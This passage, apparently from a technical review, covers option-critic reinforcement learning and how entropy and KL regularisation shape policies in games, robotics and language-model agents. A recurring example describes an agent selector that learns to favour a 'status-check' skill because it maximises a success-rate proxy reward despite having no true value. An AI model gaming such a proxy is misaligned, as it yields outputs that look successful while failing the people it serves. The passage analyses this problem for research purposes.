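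Longer options spread the penalty η over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step and γ is the discount factor for future rewards, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. At κ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, this is about 11 percent of the average for an option that ends at every step.

On Atari games, the probability that an option would end rose quickly to 100 percent when there was no cost for switching options. With the cost, options in the maze-like game Amidar lasted a long time and ended at intersections. The table shows the final scores for a version that counts only the immediate cost of each switch.

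| Switching cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A switching cost of 0.02 gave the best score in all four games, but the scores were much more erratic in another version, which also counted future switching costs. On Asterix, that version scored 700 with a cost of 0.01 and 8,700 with 0.025. The paper doesn't report the spread of these scores, so some of the variation may be chance.

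The right deliberation cost, η, also depends on the size of the rewards, because η is weighed directly against differences in value. Harb and colleagues note that a game with many high rewards needs a larger cost. In Four Rooms, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that options trained with a deliberation cost tended to end either at every step or never.

The paper's own solution trains each option to end in a predictable place, without using the task reward in the ending rule. It minimises the entropy of the state in which the option ends, which is 0 if the option always ends in the same doorway. In a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved every 20 episodes, this method learned faster than the deliberation cost, and its options ended in small regions of the maze. However, a predictable place isn't necessarily a useful one. The measure also fails if an option never ends, and the paper leaves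 a general safeguard against this as an open problem.

### Policy necrosis

These remedies are all based on the assumption that the problem is how options end. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found a different problem in the original Four Rooms agent, which they call policy necrosis. In many states, an option's sub-policy commits to a wrong action and stops learning.

Each sub-policy stores a preference for every action, divides it by a temperature τ and applies the softmax. The original settings, a temperature of 0.001 and a step size of 0.25, therefore multiply an action's advantage by 0.25 / 0.001 = 250 before it reaches the logits.

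The maze has four possible moves, so each starts with a probability of 25 percent. If the agent samples a move with an advantage of 0.008, a single update raises that move's probability to 71 percent. An advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 99.9 percent. At a temperature of 1, an advantage of 0.008 would raise it only to 25.15 percent.

After that, the policy almost stops learning in that state. This is the gravity well described in the previous section, but here the policy can fall into it after one update. Early in training, the value estimates behind that update contain almost no information, so the choice of move is close to arbitrary.

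Liu and Jing test for necrosis one state at a time. Their maze has 103 cells besides the goal and is small enough to solve exactly, so they can list the optimal moves in each cell. In the version of the task that gives a reward of -1 for every step, an option counts as necrotic in a cell if its preferred move doesn't shorten the path to the goal. In the original version, which gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, it counts as necrotic if it gives the optimal moves a combined probability below 1 percent.

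By the first test, a typical option was necrotic in about 59 percent of cells. By the second, the figure was about 50 percent.

### Repairing one option

To check that a lack of exploration was responsible, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes and then made two copies of each. One copy continued as before, while the other used the same learning rule but had its options take a random move 10 percent of the time. After another 500 episodes, they turned off the random moves and calculated the exact average number of steps each agent would need, counting at most 1,000 per episode.

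The table shows the results for the original reward, averaged over 350 matched training runs and five versions of the maze with different random disturbances.

| Options | Steps without random moves in training | Steps with them | Change | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | −251.2 | 350 of 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | −85.8 | 344 of 350 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | −9.9 | 211 of 350 |
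| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | +3.9 | 138 of 350 |

A single option with some exploration did about as well as eight options without it. The repair was also fast, with one-option agents going from 318.7 steps when the copies were made to 156.1 after ten more episodes with random moves. The factor of 250 probably helps, because it also magnifies the update when a random move is better than the one the option had converged to.

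With eight options, the random moves made performance slightly worse. The extra options had already hidden most of the damage, so the random moves had little left to repair.

### Extra options as extra attempts

Adding options could help by making each of them better, or by making them less likely to all fail in the same place. Liu and Jing separated these effects in the version with a penalty per step, using options that didn't explore and a maze where half of all moves sent the agent to a random cell. The rate of necrosis in a typical option stayed at about 59 percent whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of cells in which every option was necrotic fell from 59 to 3.9 percent, and the number of steps fell with it.

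| Options | Every option necrotic | Expected if options picked moves at random | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 220.5 |

The third column is not from the paper. Two of the four moves shorten the path in 65 cells, and only one does in the other 38. An option whose favourite move was chosen at random would therefore be wrong half the time in the first group and three quarters of the time in the second. The percentages are averages over all cells, assuming the options choose independently.

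The match is so close that the options' favourite moves appear to have been no better than random after 1,000 episodes. It also suggests that differences in difficulty between cells explain one of the paper's results. Liu and Jing calculate that eight options with a failure rate of 59.4 percent would all fail together only 1.5 percent of the time if their failures were independent. Because the measured figure is 3.9 percent, they conclude that the options tend to fail together more often than chance predicts, but the differences in difficulty account for the whole gap between the two figures.

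More options also make selection harder. With eight options, at least one was right in 96 percent of cells, but the selector chose a right one in only 53 percent, compared with about 41 percent for random choice. After skills were added, most failures came from choosing a wrong option when a right one was available.

When the options did explore, adding more of them made the agents slower. In the version with a penalty for each step, agents trained with 10 percent random moves needed an average of 36.5 steps across the five mazes with one option, 45.2 with two, 55.1 with four and 85.0 with eight. With more options, each gets a smaller share of the training time, and the selector has more of them to tell apart.

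### Does learning when to end help?

Liu and Jing also compared agents that learn when to end an option with agents that always end it after one step. In the version with a penalty per step, the two kinds of agent performed about equally well at every number of options, and both improved greatly as options were added. With eight options, the agents with the learned rule needed 117.4 steps and the one-step agents 122.5, a difference within the margin of error. Since the one-step agents improved too, the improvement can't have come from longer-lasting behaviour.

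With the original reward, the learned rule took 12 to 24 percent fewer steps with two options, about the same number with four, and 11 to 37 percent more with eight. These figures come from the last 100 training episodes, when the selector was still exploring, while the comparison above used frozen agents and a different reward. It is therefore unclear whether the reversal reflects what the agents learned or only how they behaved during training.

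The paper attributes this to the ending rule, which can block the selector's exploration. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with 75 percent probability and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.5. The better option has a 1 in 16 chance of giving nothing on its first two trials, which leaves its estimated value at 0. A selector with a bonus for rarely tried options would eventually choose it again, but the ending rule uses only the estimated values, so it never ends the weaker option. From then on, the agent receives 0.25 less reward per step on average than the better option would give.

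If the option always ends after one step, the selector can return to the better one. With more options, the selector must explore more, and the rule has more chances to block that exploration. However, the paper also gives an example where the rule helps by preventing pointless trials of a bad option. Given this example and the gains with two options, the paper's summary that learned termination contributes nothing is too strong.

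### How far the results carry

The factor of 250 comes from unusually extreme settings, and a table with a separate entry for each cell can't generalize between cells. So the 59 percent is weak evidence of how often necrosis would occur in a large neural network.

Liu and Jing found a similar pattern in two continuous versions of the maze, using small neural networks and 50 runs per setting. The agents always ended their options after one step. With a single option and no added exploration, they took 977 and 970 steps on average, close to the limit of 1,000. Random moves reduced this to 299 and 250, and an entropy bonus reduced it to 207 and 156. One of the mazes used a temperature of 0.5, so the failure doesn't require a very low temperature. But some of the fixes were large changes. In the maze with a temperature of 0.5, the runs with random moves used them half the time. In the other maze,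 the runs with an entropy bonus also used a temperature of 1 instead of 0.001.

These runs also did not measure necrosis itself, because the test needs a list of acceptable actions for every state, which is rarely available outside small, solvable environments. This matters as option-critic spreads to other systems. For example, *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) sets out option-critic updates for networks that divide their work among specialised parts.

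The experiments also kept the goal in one place. They show that extra options can compensate for poor exploration on a single task, but not whether options help an agent adapt when the task changes, which was part of the original argument for option-critic.

The method of comparison carries over more readily. If an agent improves when its list of skills grows, the new skills may only be compensating for a fault in the old ones. Checking each skill separately, and repairing the exploration first, can show whether the new skills are useful in themselves.

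### A switching cost that adapts

A fixed deliberation cost is the same whether the current option is clearly the best or about to become useless. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, make it depend on what the agent would give up by switching. The target for the cost is the lead of the current option over the best alternative, or zero if it has no lead:

$$y(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; q(s,o) - \max_{o' \ne o} q(s,o')\Big\}$$

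If two options are worth 1.0 and 0.9, the penalty should be 0.1 for ending the better one and zero for ending the weaker one. Training then makes the better option last longer and the weaker one end sooner. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one doesn't need adjusting to the size of the rewards. But if two options are nearly equal in value, the penalty is close to zero, so noise in the value estimates can still cause needless switching.

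If the agent learns the cost by maximising its reward, the cost collapses. The agent's objective is the task reward minus the costs it incurs. With the policies held fixed, lowering the cost never reduces this total, so training pushes the cost to zero wherever options end. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the cost with a separate objective, the squared difference between the cost and the target y. They treat the target as a constant in each update so that training can't reduce the error by changing the option values. The collapse to zero is a mathematical result that they didn't measure in a run.

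The first comparison of the methods used Four Rooms, with four options, 5,000 training episodes and ten runs per method. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Steps to the goal | Average option length |
|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.5 steps |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.3 steps |
| Cost that falls as the option lasts longer | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 steps |
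| Opportunity cost | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 steps |

The longest options produced by far the longest paths, so making options last is not a good aim in itself. The new method found the shortest paths with options of only three steps. However, these agents used a temperature of 0.01 and a step size of 0.25, which still magnifies updates by a factor of 25. Only the selector had added random exploration, so necrosis may have affected this comparison as well.

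The main result comes from Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target. After 250 episodes, the target was moved. In the next ten episodes, the agent reached it 52 percent of the time with the new method, 18 percent with a fixed cost of 0.02, and 15 percent with the cost that falls with duration. All three methods used four options and a discount factor of 0.999.

With ten runs per method, the uncertainty is large. The standard deviations were 27.4 points for the new method and 38.2 for the fixed cost, so the 34-point lead has a standard error of about 15 points. The new method was also ahead before the target moved, with a success rate of 99.2 percent against 92.6 for the fixed cost, so some of its lead may come from better sub-policies rather than earlier switching. Over all 250 episodes after the move, the gap narrowed to 9 points, with success rates of 96.8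 and 87.8 percent.

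## What entropy and KL terms change in the best policy

An entropy bonus helped in the maze experiments with options because the reward was right and the agents explored too little. With a success-rate reward, the problem is the reward itself. Entropy and KL terms are part of the objective, so they change which policy scores best. For a single choice, an exact formula gives that policy.

### The regularised optimum

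Suppose the selector chooses once among several skills, and skill o earns an average reward r(o). With a KL penalty of strength τ, the objective is

$$J(\mu) = \sum_o \mu(o)\, r(o) \;-\; \tau \sum_o \mu(o) \log \frac{\mu(o)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)}$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one skill to another can't raise J. The slope must therefore be the same constant c for every skill:

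$$r(o) - \tau \log \frac{\mu(o)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)} - \tau = c$$

Solving for μ(o) gives

$$\mu^*(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\tau}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength τ is also known as the temperature. Dividing the formula for one skill by the formula for another gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{\mu^*(a)}{\mu^*(b)} = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\tau}$$

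An entropy bonus is a special case of a KL penalty, in which the reference policy chooses skills uniformly at random. If the reference gives each of n skills a probability of 1/n, the KL divergence equals log n − H(μ), so penalising it is the same as rewarding entropy, apart from a constant. If an objective has both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, the temperature is the sum of their coefficients, and the entropy bonus flattens the reference distribution.

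*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory in the 2000s and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### Diluting a wrong ranking

In the invented example, the status-check, search and writing skills return success 95, 60 and 40 percent of the time, but their true values are 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows the best policy with an entropy bonus. The last column shows the best policy with the same bonus if the designer could use the true values as rewards.

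| Temperature | Status check | Search | Writing | True value | True value with the right reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.7% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 68.0% | 21.2% | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 43.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.47 | 0.47 |

A stronger bonus reduces the damage, but the status check remains the most common choice at every temperature because the bonus spreads probability across the actions without correcting their ranking. At best, the policy here chooses at random, which has a true value of 0.47, while always writing would give 0.8.

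The slope of the average true value with respect to 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, equals the covariance between the proxy reward and the true value under the current policy. In this example, skills with a higher proxy reward always have a lower true value, so the covariance is negative, and making the policy more random by raising τ always helps. If the proxy ranked some skills correctly, an intermediate temperature could be best.

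A temperature of 1 limits the harm from the wrong reward, but it would also reduce the value of training on the right reward from 0.8 to 0.57, as the last column shows. A designer who doesn't know whether the reward is right can't choose the temperature from this formula alone.

### When a KL penalty does better

A KL penalty can pull the policy towards something better than random choice. Suppose the starting model, before reinforcement learning, already prefers the useful skills, with valid calls that are 5 percent status checks, 25 percent searches and 70 percent writing. The table shows the true value of the best policy under the same success-rate reward. In the last column, half of the starting model's calls are also malformed and earn nothing.

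| Temperature | All calls valid | Half of the calls malformed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Reference policy | 0.71 | 0.36 |

If all calls are valid, the KL penalty preserves most of what the model already knew, but optimizing the reward brings no improvement, so the reference policy itself has the highest value. If half the calls are malformed, the best temperature is about 0.35. A stronger penalty leaves too many malformed calls, and a weaker one allows too many status checks.

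The slide-making agent trained without a KL penalty, though its starting model was worth staying close to, but such a penalty has to be strong enough. *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04, used as the temperature here with a reference policy that gives both actions equal probability, would still make the status check about 6,300 times as likely as a search. This figure doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which changes the effective temperature by rescaling rewards before using them.

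A reference can also keep the policy from choosing the better action often, even when the rewards are accurate. If the reference gives writing a probability of 0.1 percent and searching the rest, the best policy at a temperature of 0.1 writes only 0.7 percent of the time with the true values as rewards. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested an overconfident reference in experiments with learned control policies. The researchers fixed the reference's average action at a level that earned 60 percent of the best possible reward and varied only how much its actions spread around that average. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and returns fell or stopped improving.

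### Every skill keeps some probability

The formula gives a skill zero probability only if the reference does. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use this property in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where they train one language model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. They prove that with KL and entropy terms, the first model's best policy gives every possible output some probability. They conclude that these terms prevent it from collapsing to a deterministic policy or one limited to a few outputs.

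The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the selector in the example has full support but writes only 0.4 percent of the time. About 97 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain no writing. The paper notes that the policy concentrates on the highest-reward actions as the temperature approaches zero.

At a low temperature, even a small difference in reward can make the best policy strongly favour one skill. If two skills have success rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the odds between them at a temperature of 0.01 are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. A softmax with finite logits gives every action some probability even without regularisation, so full support doesn't show that a policy was regularised. The important quantity is how much probability the useful skills keep, which depends on the reward differences divided by the temperature.

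Reversing the two policies in the KL divergence makes this decline less steep. With an even reference and a coefficient of 0.1, writing keeps 5.7 percent of the probability instead of 0.4 percent, although the status check still gets 86 percent. Huang and colleagues prove that one strategy can take nearly all the probability under this penalty too. The reward gap needed to leave only a share ε for all other strategies grows in proportion to 1/ε, whereas under the ordinary penalty it grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

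### Several equally good answers

Entropy and KL terms do more to prevent collapse when two skills earn the same reward. The exponential in the odds formula is then 1, so with a KL term the best policy chooses between the two skills with the same odds as the reference policy. An entropy bonus makes an even split the only best policy, which counteracts random drift towards one skill.

In a small example from *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) divided 100 actions into four quarters and rewarded the first and third equally. With any KL penalty above zero, GRPO kept probability on both rewarded quarters. Self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a correct answer, collapsed onto one quarter whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

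But a policy that keeps the reference's odds also keeps its bias. If the reference prefers one of two correct answers by 50 to 1, so does the best regularised policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, including weak regularisation and equal rewards for correct answers, tend to make the best policy itself concentrated. Even perfect optimisation can then produce little variety.

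The network may also be unable to represent the best policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines this problem for rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As the temperature falls towards zero, the formula removes the invalid answers and leaves the valid ones in their original proportions. Dymetman calls this intended distribution the filtered model.

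The same coefficient can produce very different shares of valid answers, depending on how often the original model's answers are valid. Making 90 percent of answers valid requires a coefficient of 0.23 if 10 percent of the original model's answers are valid, and 0.45 if half are. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the desired share of valid answers and calculating the coefficient from it.

Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, to test what happens when a model can't represent the filtered model. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The original model produced valid sequences about 35 percent of the time. But during training, the policy could use only the second token when choosing the third, so it couldn't directly copy the first.

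| Temperature | Entropy | Share of the most common sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

As the temperature fell, the share of valid sequences rose almost to 100 percent. The policy's entropy dropped from about 3.1, when it was close to the original model, to 0.04, far below the filtered model's 2.0. The KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy rose throughout, to about 6.3, while the lowest divergence possible for a policy of the same restricted kind was 1.0. Training with eight other random starting models gave the same pattern.

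However, that closer policy was valid only 39 percent of the time, so it would be a poor replacement on a task that needs correct answers. The restriction forces a choice between validity and variety, because a policy that is always valid must tie each middle token to a single first token and can therefore produce at most three different sequences.

But the restriction doesn't explain why the policy ended up producing only one sequence. It could always start and end with 0 and choose the middle token freely. This would be just as valid as always producing 0, 0, 0 and would stay closer to the original model, so it would score higher on the objective. The last part of the collapse must therefore come from the gradient training, which failed to find this better policy. Dymetman also reports collapse at low temperatures with an unrestricted policy, and found that starting from a solution at a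 moderate temperature substantially reduced it.

Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee. The argument probably matters less for a selector with a separate probability for each named skill, since it can represent any mixture of those skills. It matters more for long sequences of choices and for networks that share parameters between situations.

### Finding the best policy more easily

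Even when a regularised objective has a slightly worse best policy, it may help training reach a good one. For two skills with logits θ₁ and θ₂, an entropy bonus changes the earlier formula for the gap to

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1-\theta_2) = 2p(1-p)\big[(r_1-r_2) - \tau(\theta_1-\theta_2)\big]$$

The new term always pushes the gap towards zero, and pushes harder when the gap is large. In the earlier example, with true values of 0.8 and 0.6, a selector that wrote 1 percent of the time and otherwise searched needed 270 updates to reach an even split. A temperature of 0.1 reduces this to about 100. With a short list of skills, software can calculate the entropy part exactly from the selector's probabilities, so the push continues even when no attempt uses the rare skill.

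The bonus also stops the selector from committing fully to the better skill. The gap between the two skills' logits stops growing at (r₁ − r₂)/τ = 2, where the selector chooses the better skill 88 percent of the time. Reducing the bonus during training removes this problem.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, studied entropy bonuses in a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the gradients exactly to remove sampling noise. About 25 percent of random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward without an entropy bonus, while none did with a bonus that faded during training. Without the bonus, the two solutions lay on flat regions of the objective, separated by a valley of poor policies. Making the policy more random and adding the bonus created a path between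 the solutions along which the objective improved.

They also trained simulated robots with different amounts of random variation in their actions, then tested them without it. In the one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker, the more random policies tolerated larger learning rates and finished with average rewards two to eight times higher than those of a policy with little variation. In HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, all the policies reached similar rewards, so the benefit depends on the environment. The researchers ran each setting five times and caution that this limits finer comparisons.

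This is good evidence that entropy can help with early commitment, but it doesn't show that entropy corrects a bad reward, because Ahmed and colleagues judge success by the same reward the agent trains on. With a success-rate reward, smoother optimisation could bring the selector to the status check more reliably.

### Robustness to a different reward

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, do address errors in the reward. They prove that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward over a certain set of alternative rewards. For a single choice at a temperature of 1, this rests on an inequality that holds for any policy μ and any alternative reward r̃:

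$$\sum_o \mu(o)\,\tilde r(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o \mu(o)\,r(o) + H(\mu) - \log \sum_o e^{\,r(o)-\tilde r(o)}$$

The last term measures how far the alternative reward falls below the training reward. It doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest sum of reward and entropy also has the highest guaranteed minimum. If r is the success rate of the three skills and r̃ is their true value, the last term is about 1.45.

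| Policy | Guaranteed minimum | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy with an entropy bonus | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Random choice | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Always check the status | −0.50 | 0 |
| Always write | −1.05 | 0.80 |

The guarantee holds in every row, but the policy with the lowest guarantee is the best. A guarantee has to cover every reward in the set, including rewards under which writing is worthless. It limits the damage from an unknown error but doesn't show which skill the designer wanted.

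Eysenbach and Levine tested the reward result on four simulated control tasks. Policies trained with and without entropy regularisation both got high rewards on the original tasks, but only the regularised ones did well under the worst-case reward, r − log μ, whose average is the average reward plus the entropy. The test therefore confirms the result for the set of rewards it covers, but gives little evidence about what happens when a designer rewards the wrong action.

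Their experiments on changes in the environment are closer to practical use. After a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, the researchers placed an obstacle in its way. The policy from ordinary training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the regularised policy used many routes and often got around it. In a task of inserting a peg into a hole, both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time when the researchers moved the hole slightly. When they moved it 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the regularised policy still succeeded, and both failed at larger shifts.

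This kind of robustness could help an agent whose usual tool stops working, if the alternatives it has kept are useful. But it requires a large entropy coefficient, and the guarantee for changes in the environment applies only if the agent trains on a more pessimistic version of the intended reward. Calculating that version generally requires knowing how random the environment is in each state.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, some training reward makes the entropy-regularised policy the best worst-case choice. The proof sets this training reward to the logarithm of that best policy's probabilities, so the designer must find the policy before constructing the reward.

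## What entropy bonuses have done in training

Entropy bonuses have worked well in games and simulated robotics, but much less well in training language models. Cui and colleagues (2025) described how, when a model learns to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, its entropy falls quickly while its accuracy rises, and the accuracy stops improving once the entropy is nearly gone. On some of these tasks, they found the same accuracy whatever the size of the entropy bonus. Shen (2025) cites both findings and tries to explain them in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*.

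### A plain bonus on mathematical problems

Shen trained two models of about 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, with and without an entropy bonus. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on 7,500 problems, with 16 attempts at each and a bonus coefficient of 0.002. The other model, already trained on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1, trained on 40,000 problems with eight attempts at each. The table gives the average accuracy over six test sets. AEnt, in the last row, is Shen's modified bonus.

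| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with a plain bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

The plain bonus added less than a point to either model's score. It did reduce the training needed to match GRPO's best score, from 57 to 49 GPU hours for the first model and from 237 to 215 for the second.

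Shen also proves that, for a softmax policy, the slope of the expected reward is at most twice the entropy. A policy with almost no entropy therefore has almost no slope to follow, which would explain why gains stall. But a very random policy can also have no slope to follow, for example when every answer earns the same reward.

Under GRPO, the first model had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its scores levelled off. With the plain bonus, the coefficient kept the entropy steady early in training, but at around the same point the entropy began to swing widely and the scores again levelled off. In another run with a constant coefficient, the entropy shot up midway through training, a failure known as entropy explosion. The model's answers grew longer and repeated the same reasoning, without scoring any higher.

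### Many tokens and few good ones

Shen's explanation for the weak results is that a language model chooses from a huge vocabulary at every step, and very few of the possible responses are any good. Suppose that training with an entropy coefficient λ continues until the slope of the regularised objective is no larger than ε. Then the policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\lambda C} + \lambda\,(L \log n - \log m)$$

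where n is the size of the vocabulary, L is the maximum length of a response, m is the number of optimal responses and C depends on the policy. Without a bonus, the corresponding bound is proportional to ε instead of ε², so the first term reflects how the bonus helps training to converge. The second term is the price of randomness.

At a coefficient of 0.002, the reward lost to the entropy bonus is at most about 0.006 for one choice among 16 instruction files, one of them correct. For a response of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with one optimal response, the bound is about 23. The largest possible reward on a mathematical problem is 1, so for long responses the bound doesn't rule out total failure. The bound shows how the possible loss grows, but not how large the loss is in practice.

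There is an exact formula for a single choice. Suppose the good actions earn 1, the others earn 0, and the temperature is 0.1.

| Actions | Good actions | Chance that the best regularised policy picks a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 15 | 77% |

With an entropy bonus, each bad action gets very little probability, but 100,000 of them together can outweigh the good one. In Shen's simulation with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

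A selector with a short list of skills avoids most of this problem. By this argument, an entropy bonus applied only to the choice of skill would do little harm, even if the same bonus applied to every word would do a great deal.

### A bonus that adjusts itself

AEnt makes two changes to the plain bonus. It calculates the entropy over only the more probable tokens at each step, leaving out a quarter or a third of the vocabulary, so that it doesn't reward the model for spreading probability over tokens that make no sense. It also adjusts the coefficient during training to keep the entropy within a range. If H is the entropy, each update changes the coefficient by

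$$\Delta\lambda = \beta \max(0,\, H_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; \beta \max(0,\, H - H_{\text{high}})$$

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the entropy range was 0.15 to 0.24 and β was 0.002. The coefficient doesn't change while entropy is inside the range. At an entropy of 0.05, it would rise by 0.0002 per update, taking 35 updates to go from 0.002 to 0.009, the maximum that Shen allowed.

AEnt scored 1.6 and 1.9 points higher than the plain bonus on average. When Shen replaced the adjustable coefficient with a constant one, scores stayed about the same, but entropy exploded and responses grew longer. Adjusting the coefficient therefore kept training stable, and the higher scores presumably came from leaving out the improbable tokens.

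But Shen's theory doesn't explain that gain well. Removing a third of a vocabulary of 100,000 lowers the logarithm of its size only from 11.5 to 11.1, so the corresponding term in the bound falls by less than 4 percent. The gain may also be partly luck. Shen compared one model per method, chosen for its high test scores, and the largest gap was on AIME 2024, where a lead of 5 points amounts to one and a half problems out of 30.

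### Agents whose entropy swings

All of this concerns models that write one long answer. For agents that act over 30 or more turns with a single reward at the end, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *EPO* that the main danger is uncontrolled swings in entropy rather than entropy collapse.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments. With PPO, the older method that GRPO modifies, entropy on ScienceWorld fluctuated severely and reward hardly rose. They attribute this to the same parameters controlling every turn, so that encouraging exploration in the first turns also makes the last turns more random, and the reward comes too late to correct either.

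Xu and colleagues tried giving a larger entropy bonus to early turns than to late ones, but this did worse than a uniform bonus. The paper gives two incompatible explanations. In its introduction, the entropy curve for early turns is nearly the same under both schemes, as is the curve for late turns, which supports the argument about shared parameters. In a later analysis, the entropy of late turns drops too fast under the uneven bonus, which would mean that the weighting did affect early and late turns differently.

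Their own method, EPO, combines an entropy bonus with a penalty for leaving a corridor around the average entropy of all earlier training steps. If that average is H̄, a token with entropy H costs

$$\max(0,\; \kappa_l \bar{H} - H) + \max(0,\; H - \kappa_r \bar{H})$$

where κ_l and κ_r set the edges of the corridor. With an average of 0.5 and invented limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the corridor runs from 0.4 to 0.6. A token with an entropy of 2 then costs 1.4, and a token with an entropy of 0.1 costs 0.3.

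The table shows average success rates after convergence, over three runs, on kinds of task that the agents had seen in training.

| Training | ScienceWorld, PPO | ScienceWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, PPO | ALFWorld, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.4% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 63.3% |
| With EPO | 96.8% | 83.8% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 152 percent is the relative improvement in the first column. Ordinary GRPO reached 81.6 percent on the same tasks, so switching to it would have closed about three quarters of that gap without EPO. In two of the other three columns, the gain was only 1 or 2 points. PPO's best success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.8 to 85.4 percent.

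Still, the corridor seems to matter where training is unstable. On ScienceWorld, the success rate levelled off at 50 to 60 percent with a bonus but no corridor, and reached 80 to 100 percent with the full method.

The theoretical argument for the corridor is weaker, because it can hold only for short episodes. Xu and colleagues state that each error feeds into the next turn, so in the worst case the entropy's total deviation grows with the square of the number of turns. They state that the corridor reduces this to linear growth. But a token's entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so over many turns the total deviation can't grow faster than linearly even without the corridor.

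The corridor could also be a poor fit for choosing skills, because it penalizes too much certainty at every token, including a token that names a tool when only one tool is right. A selector that has correctly learned to be certain would receive a small penalty at every such choice.

### Convergence, eruption and subsidence

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, also found that agents' entropy rises and falls, but they give a different reason. They trained Qwen and Llama models on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, using GRPO and a related method, GIGPO. Entropy first fell, then rose sharply, and kept repeating this cycle.

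Early in training, the agent mainly learns the required format. The share of valid actions rises quickly, and entropy falls because probability moves from many kinds of malformed output to a much smaller set of valid actions.

By then, correct and incorrect attempts look very similar inside the network, so lowering the probability of an incorrect attempt also lowers the probability of correct ones. Suppose a correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and a log-probability gradient of length 1, while an incorrect attempt has an advantage of −1 and a gradient of length 2. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the update raises the correct attempt's log-probability by 1 unit. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, penalising the incorrect attempt takes away 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 units, so the correct attempt's log-probability falls by 0.6 units despite its positive advantage.

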